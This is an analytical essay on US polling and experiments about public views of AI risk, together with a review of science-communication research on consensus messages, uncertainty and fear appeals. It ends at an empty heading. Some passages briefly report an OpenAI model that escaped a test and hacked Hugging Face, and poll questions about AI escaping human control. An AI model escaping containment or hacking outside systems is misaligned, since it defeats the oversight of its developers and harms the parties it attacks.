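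"Don't care" is too strong. A voter who can pick only two issues may be very worried about AI and still choose her rent and her mother's medical bills, because those are due this month. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain's example is abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so.

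In a Fox News poll published the day before The Argument's began, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The two polls seem to contradict each other because their questions differed. Fox News asked about AI by itself, and people can easily call a problem urgent when they don't have to give anything up for it, whereas The Argument made them choose. The Argument's 6% is therefore more useful than Fox News's 77% to a politician deciding what to campaign on.

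### Did fear of extinction jump in September?

Several pollsters asked about the dangers of AI in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The table paraphrases each pollster's questions.

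| Poll | When | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
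| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The poll results alone don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because a man who put the chance of extinction at 10% all year could have joined two majorities without changing his mind. In June he would probably have told The Argument that extinction was unlikely. In September he could have told Politico that the risk was moderate, and Quinnipiac that he was somewhat concerned.

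The polls differ in other ways too. The Argument surveyed only registered voters, and the CBS question covers harm far short of extinction. Politico's result also depends on how readers treat the word "moderate". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) counts everyone who chose "moderate" as part of that majority. Without them, the figure is 37%, and "terrified" is a strong word even for some of those people. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

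Pollsters have to repeat the same question to measure a change. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March and again at the end of September whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, so three weeks of headlines about extinction had no visible effect on it. But someone can fear extinction and still find AI useful day to day, so this question could easily miss a rise in that fear.

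Gallup (2026) has asked a similar question for longer. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's at least partly because Gallup also offers the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the best evidence that fear of extinction has changed. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about it (45% against 42%). By 2026, 61% of liberals were worried, while the figure for conservatives had hardly changed, at 44%. Politico's poll shows a smaller gap in the same direction, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Americans may still agree about AI in general, as University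 of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found, but they are starting to divide over whether it could end humanity.

YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it can't show how much of the rise followed Coxon's warning. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions on AI in February and March, and about 1,300 again in June and July, using a panel that it recruits by random sampling. Both rounds finished before Coxon resigned, so a third could help show how much opinion changed afterward.

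### How many people want a pause?

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on what other options people are given. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that AI was safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so many people must have supported both.

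In a Politico poll that offered two positions, 48% said AI was already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development, and only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

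| Poll | Choice offered | Support for a pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support for a pause, separately from other policies | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four positions, including slowing down | 30% |

Many people may mainly want AI companies to be more careful, and will accept a pause if it is the only cautious answer available. That probably explains the results better than a real halving of support for a pause, which is unlikely in a year when warnings became much more common. Sponsors can use the choice of answers to their advantage. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and its survey suits that campaign better than Quinnipiac's four-way question would. A company that opposes a pause could honestly quote the 30%.

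Some poll results don't depend on such fine distinctions. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Few people seem to want AI companies to go faster, but polls can't measure precisely how much slower people want them to go.

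### Fear and hope

Researchers test which messages persuade people by randomly assigning them to different messages and comparing their answers afterwards, since a poll can only show what people believe. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran such an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a dissertation and published a summary on the EA Forum.

Participants in three of the four groups read an article explaining that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear version described only the risks, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control group, read none of the articles.

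| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| How high people rated the risk | The fear article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it; the hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the three weren't significant |
| Support for a six-month pause | The fear article raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk about the risk in the next six months | The fear and hope articles raised it slightly |

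Among people who read the fear article, 9% chose the highest rating on a seven-point scale of existential risk, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also cut the share who chose the lowest rating to a third of the control group's. These are noticeable effects for one article, but more than 90% of its readers still didn't choose the highest rating.

The forum's automatically generated summary of the post overstated the results. According to the summary, a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation", but Johanna had found no significant difference between the hope article and the others. A campaigner who read only the summary might drop a frightening message that works just as well.

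Johanna also looked for reasons behind the results. Frightened participants supported regulation more, as did those who thought it would work and those who found the article credible. Readers found the fear article less credible. This could explain why the hope article increased support for regulation without making people especially hopeful, since its readers learned that someone could do something about the problem. This part of the analysis is weaker because Johanna assigned the articles at random, but not the emotions. People who already liked regulation may have been more willing to believe both that it works and that the article was right.

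The experiment also used only one article for each tone. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, pointed out that something else about an article could have caused its effect. The hope article differed in information as well as mood. Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the experiment tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, a programme run by the team behind LessWrong, funded the experiment. The funder had a reason to want effective warnings but no obvious stake in whether fear or hope worked better.

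### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments to answer this question, which divides AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. They then rated several dangers.

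Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, such as biased hiring software. The headlines raised participants' concern about extinction but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which was much higher to begin with.

This is strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people think present harms matter less. It is weaker evidence about salience, because participants could rate both dangers highly. If Hoes and Gilardi had asked them to name the one AI problem the government should deal with first, more people choosing extinction would have meant fewer choosing other problems. Legislators with time for only one AI bill this year face that sort of choice. The experiments also tested the effect of a few headlines rather than years of coverage.

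Polls after Coxon's resignation fit the finding. Despite three weeks of news about AI escaping human control, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. In the Associated Press poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Neither poll has an earlier result to compare with, so the news may have distracted people somewhat from present harms, but they were clearly still concerned about them.

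### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), is the study least favourable to extinction messages. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

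The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times and so saw each message about three times. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling rather than least compelling. A score near zero means that the two happened about equally often.

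MaxDiff is good at ranking messages, because participants can't rate everything highly. But it measures only how a message compares with the others. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction would get 25. If most people find the first slightly more compelling, it will win nearly every comparison, and the message about extinction will look like a failure even though it would persuade 25 people to sign. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

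In Johanna's experiment, articles about catastrophe raised support for regulation compared with no article. Trippenbach and colleagues instead compared messages about extinction with messages about other dangers. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between their results, because a warning about extinction can persuade people and still persuade fewer of them than a warning about jobs.

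Each theme's average also depends on just three messages. One message about mental health, in which a chatbot therapist makes someone doubt what is real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. The researchers matched the messages for length and found that theme mattered more than style, but three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could write about extinction, and a different set could have done better or worse.

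Responses varied somewhat by age. Existential risk came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that it was the worst theme "across all demographics". In other groups it was usually last or second to last. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, and people aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Messages about weapons did best with the oldest participants and with Trump voters.

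The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that don't resemble anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which argues for campaigning on everyday concerns, so the result supports their employer's strategy. But they say that warnings of extinction have moved them, and they also want policies that would reduce catastrophic risks. They hope that public anger about, for example, a chatbot's role in a teenager's suicide will lead to safety tests and independent audits, which could later catch systems that are more dangerous.

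They also warn that legislators might respond with an age limit for chatbots and decide that nothing more is needed. An age limit might satisfy parents, but it wouldn't help anyone check whether a new model could escape its developers' control.

### From present to future harms

The Engagious dial tests of July and August 2026 combined the two approaches. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious tested its scripts on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on two days in each month.

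The script started with problems people already knew about, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and threats to privacy. It then turned to the OpenAI model that had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Only after that did it raise the possibility of people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power, and of AI becoming a threat by itself. It ended with six policies:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
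- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" for a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress doesn't act.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

Engagious reports that this sequence worked with men and women, both liberal and conservative. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement.

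In July, the script warned that AI was making people "dumber", but people rejected this argument because it didn't match their own experience of using AI. In August, Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, especially among liberals.

In July, participants supported the six policies whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. This is reasonable, since the policies could also reduce other harms. A campaigner who wants companies to report incidents may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

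Engagious doesn't report testing the script in any other order, so a version that began with extinction and ended with jobs might have done as well. It also doesn't say how many people took part, how high they turned their dials or who paid for the research. Engagious tested an optimistic script for the other side too, with promises about health, food and the economy, and concluded that its arguments were weak. A fair test would use a script written by people who believe those promises.

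Engagious disagrees less with Trippenbach and colleagues about warnings of catastrophe than it seems to. Before the summer of 2026, a message about AI escaping human control had to describe an imagined future. By August, Engagious could describe something that had happened to a real company, Hugging Face, and most participants hadn't heard of it. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that people respond to dangers they can easily picture, so they might have expected this story to help. Repeating their MaxDiff test with a message about the incident would show whether extinction still ranks last.

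### A talk at Harvard

The largest probabilities in any of these studies come from the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the talk.

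About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median can rise by 20 percentage points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

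These estimates are far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since people taking the Harvard survey had to assume that companies would develop AI largely without outside interference. Kestin and Soares also point out that AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys. But self-selection probably matters most. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be more worried about AI than average, or at least more interested in it, and half of this audience had already put the risk in the 40–60% range or higher before Soares spoke. The 70% figure therefore doesn't represent opinion at Harvard, let alone among the public.

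Self-selection is less of a problem for the change in people's answers, because each person's second answer is compared with their own first one. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Nothing else is likely to have changed people's view of AI within about an hour, but answering the same question twice can affect the second answer, especially when everyone knows what the speaker hopes to hear. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure but don't remove it. Kestin and Soares could have randomly assigned some people to hear a talk on another subject first. They could also have surveyed everyone again a month later, because without a later survey nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

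Newcomers seemed to change their minds most. Among the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The pattern is plausible, because experts have usually heard the arguments before. However, the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people whose opinions had just changed may have been more inclined to say they hadn't known much.

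The event hardly changed how many people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, because 93% already agreed beforehand. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People can agree with that statement without ranking AI against other domestic problems, so their agreement is weak evidence about salience.

Soares, one of the paper's two authors, gave the talk himself and campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, so he had a clear interest in showing that the talk worked. An independent researcher would have been a better judge of it. His involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper itself lists most of these weaknesses.

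### What people do

None of these studies counted letters to politicians, donations or signatures. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read or talk about AI risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act. But people often don't do what they intend to do. For example, people in the researchers' own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The theme that won the message test may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to sign anything.

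Researchers could test this cheaply by ending an experiment with a link to a real petition and counting how many people in each group sign it.

Web searches are closer to behaviour than poll answers are, since people make them without being asked. Trippenbach and colleagues studied Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

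This suggests that one family's story led more people to look for a political answer than years of warnings about the danger to humanity did. But the researchers concede that search figures are volatile and don't predict lasting campaigns. Someone searching for "AI regulation" could also be a student writing an essay or an opponent of regulation. The data also ends a year before Coxon's posts, which drew a much larger audience than any earlier warning of extinction.

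Political action can also come before any measured change in public opinion. The day after Coxon's posts, Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Politico's poll began four days later. Sanders and other politicians may have guessed that voters would be alarmed, or may have been alarmed themselves.

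## What does science communication research say about bridging audiences?

For about 40 years, researchers have studied how scientists can communicate with people who don't share their training or values. They have found that facts usually change people's knowledge more than their views on what should be done, and that listeners also judge whether to trust the speaker. Most of this research concerns climate change, nuclear power, food and medicine. Some findings don't carry over to AI, because climate scientists agree far more about the cause of global warming than AI researchers do about the risk of extinction from AI.

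### The deficit model

In the 1980s many scientists and officials thought that people distrusted new technology because they didn't understand it. Critics call this the deficit model. If it is right, more information should lead the public to agree with the experts.

The best-known evidence against it is in Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in northern England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on the hills where their flocks grazed. Scientists initially said the caesium would have no effect. In June the government banned the farmers from moving or slaughtering sheep, and scientists expected the ban to last three weeks. When Wynne published his study six years later, about 150 local farms were still under restrictions.

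The scientists had assumed that caesium would behave as it does in clay, which binds it so that plants absorb little. But the hills had peaty soil, where plants kept absorbing it and sheep kept eating the plants. The scientists also ignored farmers who warned that fencing sheep in to test a soil treatment would ruin the experiment, because animals used to roaming would lose condition. They later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

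The farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where the authorities had concealed the full extent of a fire in 1957. Wynne argues that people judge scientific advice partly by their experience of the institutions behind it. The farmers had lost trust for good reasons, so a lesson on radioactivity wouldn't have restored it.

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) warned that such arguments can go too far and dissolve the boundary between experts and the public. They saw the farmers as experts on sheep, but argued that this doesn't give everyone an equal say on every technical question. Wynne (2008) replied that they had misread him. Separating kinds of expertise is useful for AI too. A teacher knows things about chatbots in classrooms that their developers don't, but she learns little from her job about whether a future model could escape human control.

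In *Science in society*, Sturgis and Allum (2004) found that knowledge clearly mattered to people's attitudes to science, though in a more complicated way than the deficit model implies. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Among people of similar age, sex and education, those who scored one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher on knowledge had attitudes to science that were only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable on average.

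The correlation between scientific knowledge and attitudes also varied by subject. It was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, about zero for genetically modified food and slightly negative for environmental science. People who knew more about biology tended to view modified food slightly more favourably, so relevant knowledge may matter more than general science education.

Sturgis and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, extended the work to about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more science were more positive about it in every country except Morocco. The test of knowledge was crude, since one of its three questions asked only whether people had ever heard of a vaccine. The paper also cites studies of disputed subjects in which the link disappeared or reversed among conservatives and religious people.

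The US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) concludes that the deficit model "is wrong". People may understand what scientists know and still disagree about what to do, because they also consider their own goals and values. In *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (2007), Bauer, Allum and Miller accept the criticism of the deficit model but think the argument over it confused the issue. The survey results partly support both the model and its critics, since knowledge matters but explains little of why people disagree.

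People on opposite sides of the AI debate rely on the deficit model. Some safety researchers think the public would be alarmed if it understood superintelligence, while some engineers think the public would calm down if it understood how language models work. Either could be true of particular people, but neither follows from the surveys. There is also no agreed set of correct answers about future AI that the public could be missing.

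Building trust, like supplying facts, has limits. The experiments reported in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (2025), with 3,761 participants, raised people's trust in science but had no detectable effect on whether they intended to get vaccinated, wear a mask, wash their hands or keep their distance from others. Similarly, people might come to trust an AI company more and believe its warnings, but carry on as before.

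### Consensus messages

Some researchers think one fact has special power, namely how far experts agree. When people can't judge the evidence themselves, they often treat agreement among experts as a sign that a claim is correct. van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, propose that the effect works in three steps:

1. People learn that 97% of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate, so they raise their estimate of how far scientists agree.
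2. They then become surer that climate change is real and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more.
3. These changes make them more willing to support public action.

The researchers tested this on 1,104 Americans, who answered questions on 100-point scales before and after most of them saw a message about the 97%. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with a control group. Each extra point of perceived agreement then went with a rise of 0.15 points in the belief that humans cause climate change, so the message's expected effect on that belief was:

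**12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points**

Following every path through van der Linden and colleagues' model in this way gives a rise of about 1.3 points in worry and only about 0.5 points in support for action. The evidence for the later steps is also weaker, because the researchers assigned the messages at random, but not the changes in belief that followed. Something else about the people whose beliefs changed could explain why they also supported more action.

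Critics, notably the law professor Dan Kahan, argue that years of publicity about the consensus barely changed public opinion, and that people reject evidence that conflicts with their politics. Van der Linden and colleagues answer that earlier campaigns reached too few people and had to compete with misinformation. In their experiment, Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, partly because they started with lower estimates of the consensus.

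The largest later test supports their claim about the first step but not the last. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, showed messages to 10,527 people. The table gives the effect size of the 97% message for each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how far scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
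| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

Only the first result reaches 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. The data slightly favoured the message having no direct effect on support for action. Two-thirds of participants had a university degree. Beforehand, 72% had underestimated the consensus, so they had room to raise their estimates.

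Consensus messages about climate change can't simply be adapted for AI, because AI researchers have no equivalent of the 97% agreement reported among climate scientists. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. It is therefore misleading to say either that experts agree AI could wipe us out or that serious researchers don't believe this. A speaker can still describe the disagreement accurately, and those percentages would be informative both to people who think only a few eccentrics are worried and to people who think the whole field is.

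Većkalov and colleagues' results suggest that this would do little to persuade anyone. In their study, adding that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis worked no better than the 97% message alone. Participants already knew the 88% figure fairly accurately, but the researchers suspect that it may also be too low to convince people. If so, a figure near 50% would probably do even less, though it could help people understand the debate.

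Reporters can obscure agreement among scientists by giving sceptics disproportionate space. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites research in which such coverage lowered readers' estimates of how many scientists agree. Quoting experts on both sides is fairer when the subject is extinction from AI, provided the reporter also says how common each view is.

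### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists and journalists often fear that people will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read short news-style texts, some on disputed subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some texts expressed uncertainty as a numerical range and others described it in words. The ranges reduced trust only slightly. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

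A follow-up with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found that vague wording reduced trust more than giving a range did. Saying only that a figure was uncertain consistently made people trust the figure less, and in one of the two studies it also made them trust the source less. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a phrase like "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

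Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust in a speaker who later turns out to be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes an experiment in which people heard a government representative discuss a COVID-19 vaccine and then learned that it worked less well than expected. Their trust fell less if the representative had admitted uncertainty at the start. The scientists in Wynne's study did not admit theirs. If they had said that their three-week estimate assumed peat behaves like clay, and that they hadn't checked this, they could have changed their minds without seeming dishonest, and a farmer might have told them about the peat.

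Other results are mixed. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* reports that many studies find giving a range has no effect on trust, and that admitting uncertainty may make a speaker seem more honest but less competent. Audiences that already distrust a speaker may see such an admission as a way of avoiding responsibility, though people are even more suspicious of claims that something is absolutely safe, according to *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*. This matters for AI companies because most Americans distrust the companies' leaders.

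Ranges for extinction risk also differ from those in official statistics. An unemployment estimate of 4.8% to 5.2% reflects a survey's margin of error, which anyone can calculate, while a researcher's p(doom) of 5% to 30% reflects how unsure she feels. These experiments didn't test whether people trust a range based on personal judgment as much as one based on a survey, but a careful speaker can at least explain where the numbers come from.

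### Fear, and something to do about it

In a 1965 experiment at Yale, Howard Leventhal and two colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also got a map showing the campus health centre and were asked to plan when they would go for an injection. About 28% of these students got the injection, compared with about 3% of the others. The more frightening booklets made students more likely to say they would go, but no more likely to go.

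Later reviews disagree about how well fear works alone. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (0.29 on the scale used in the table above). Messages worked better if they also told people that they could do something effective, but the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired. A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and two colleagues included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it. A greater threat changed behaviour in these experiments only when people felt able to respond.

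Both reviews support giving a frightened audience something to do, but this is harder with AI than with tetanus. A tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, while one letter to a politician barely changes the risk of human extinction. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone within ten years may reasonably doubt that signing a petition will help. A campaigner can offer a smaller goal that people could plausibly affect, such as a vote on one bill. Johanna's experiment with hopeful and frightening articles about AI can't show whether this would work, because she measured only opinions and intentions, whereas the plan in the tetanus experiment affected what students did.

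### When a risk becomes a badge

People sometimes treat an opinion about a risk as a sign of which group they belong to. Kahan calls this cultural cognition. In a 2011 study, he and two colleagues described a fictional scientist with impressive qualifications to Americans and asked whether he was an expert. Some versions said he thought climate change was dangerous, and others, with the same qualifications, said he thought the danger was uncertain. People were much more likely to call him an expert when his conclusion suited their values. If the same happens with AI, each side will consider the professors who agree with it more qualified and sincerely believe that the real experts share its view.

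*Who is at risk of bias?* (2024) confirmed that people find research more credible when it fits their existing attitudes. The effect was no stronger among people who were generally mistrustful or disliked ambiguity.

Većkalov and colleagues' results show a limit to the theory, because the consensus message didn't backfire among people on the right. As a group, they corrected their estimates of the consensus slightly more than people on the left did, because they had started further from the truth. But among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left tended to move more. People can accept an unwelcome fact about what scientists think, although their politics may make them slower to do so. They can also accept it without changing their minds about policy.

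Fear of AI doesn't yet reliably show which political side an American is on, but the growing gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's surveys suggests that it may be starting to. Among people who follow the subject closely, "doomer" and "accelerationist" already show which camp someone belongs to. The National Academies note that the usual advice is to involve people early, and that researchers know less about what works once a subject has become controversial. Anyone who wants to keep AI risk from dividing people by party therefore has a reason to act soon.

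### Bridges between safety and ethics researchers

Experts have trouble talking to one another too. Roytburg and Miller's network study found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and it also measured how the two camps connect. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the relevant papers from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their network contains the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the relevant papers.

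One of Roytburg and Miller's measures was the number of steps between researchers through shared co-authors. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same people. The two camps are somewhat further apart than chance would predict.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. They conclude that contact depends on a small elite and could easily break down. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels. Most of the concentration is therefore unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics, and probably arises because a few researchers write papers with many others.

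The 83.1% figure also needs careful interpretation. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were within their own camp. The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if every link joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each. That calculation has no separate category for authors who work on both, although 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded them or assigned each to a side. The camps are real, but many researchers may already work in both.

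Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the two camps deal with their differences. Researchers may try to discredit the other side, refuse to discuss the disagreement, or share a conference while talking past each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the fourth way, "critical bridging", in which researchers state openly what they disagree about and cooperate where they can. They propose starting with shared problems and leaving worldviews alone.

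They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers to find such problems. Both groups of researchers worry about AI systems that nobody can explain, misleading tests of what AI can do, poor information about training data, deliberate misuse and weak regulation, but they often want different things from a solution. For example, ethics researchers may want a bank's software to explain a refused loan so that the customer can challenge it, while safety researchers want to see inside a model so that they can stop it from failing. One tool might serve both purposes, but only if it is designed for both.

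The camps could also borrow each other's methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people an AI system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, a method absent from the ethics papers. The two camps' papers have also become more similar in wording, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. This may reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that AI writing tools could be making all papers sound the same.

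One person classified all the papers, and the collection leaves out forum posts, where much of the safety field's discussion takes place. No one tested whether working on a shared problem makes researchers less hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that cooperation can weaken a justified criticism. An ethics researcher who thinks a company shouldn't build a system at all gains little from helping to make the system easier to explain.

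### Boundary organisations and dialogue events

A boundary organisation works between groups that distrust each other, usually scientists and politicians, and answers to both. One example is the Health Effects Institute in the United States, which the government's environmental agency and the motor industry both fund. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked air pollution to early deaths. The institute arranged for outside researchers to reanalyse the data, who confirmed the main result in 2000. Because carmakers helped fund the institute, they couldn't easily dismiss the finding as the work of activists.

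*International AI Safety Report 2026* does a similar job by summarising research for governments, but no one can test claims about human extinction by repeating a study. A boundary organisation for AI could more easily settle narrower disputes, such as whether a model broke out of a test. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring the two research camps together, though Roytburg and Miller observe that even its call for papers tends to put them on separate tracks. The National Academies found little information on how science communication affects policy, and called for research into when boundary organisations succeed.

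Dialogue events bring people together to discuss a subject, but they don't always lead to agreement. In 2003 the British government held a national debate on genetically modified crops called *GM Nation?*, with hundreds of local meetings. Most participants opposed the crops. The organisers also ran separate discussion groups with people who hadn't volunteered out of strong interest. As these people learned more, they worried more about the risks but also became readier to accept some benefits. Officials who hoped that discussion would calm the public had relied on the deficit model, but they did learn what people objected to.

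The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with AI in 2023. Over eight weeks, it had 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics discuss why they disagreed. Neither group moved much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.12%. The participants came to understand the disagreement better, and found that much of it came from different assumptions about how the world works. The group was small and the organisers had picked people with opposing views, but the result supports Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's decision to start with problems rather than worldviews.

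### What to do differently

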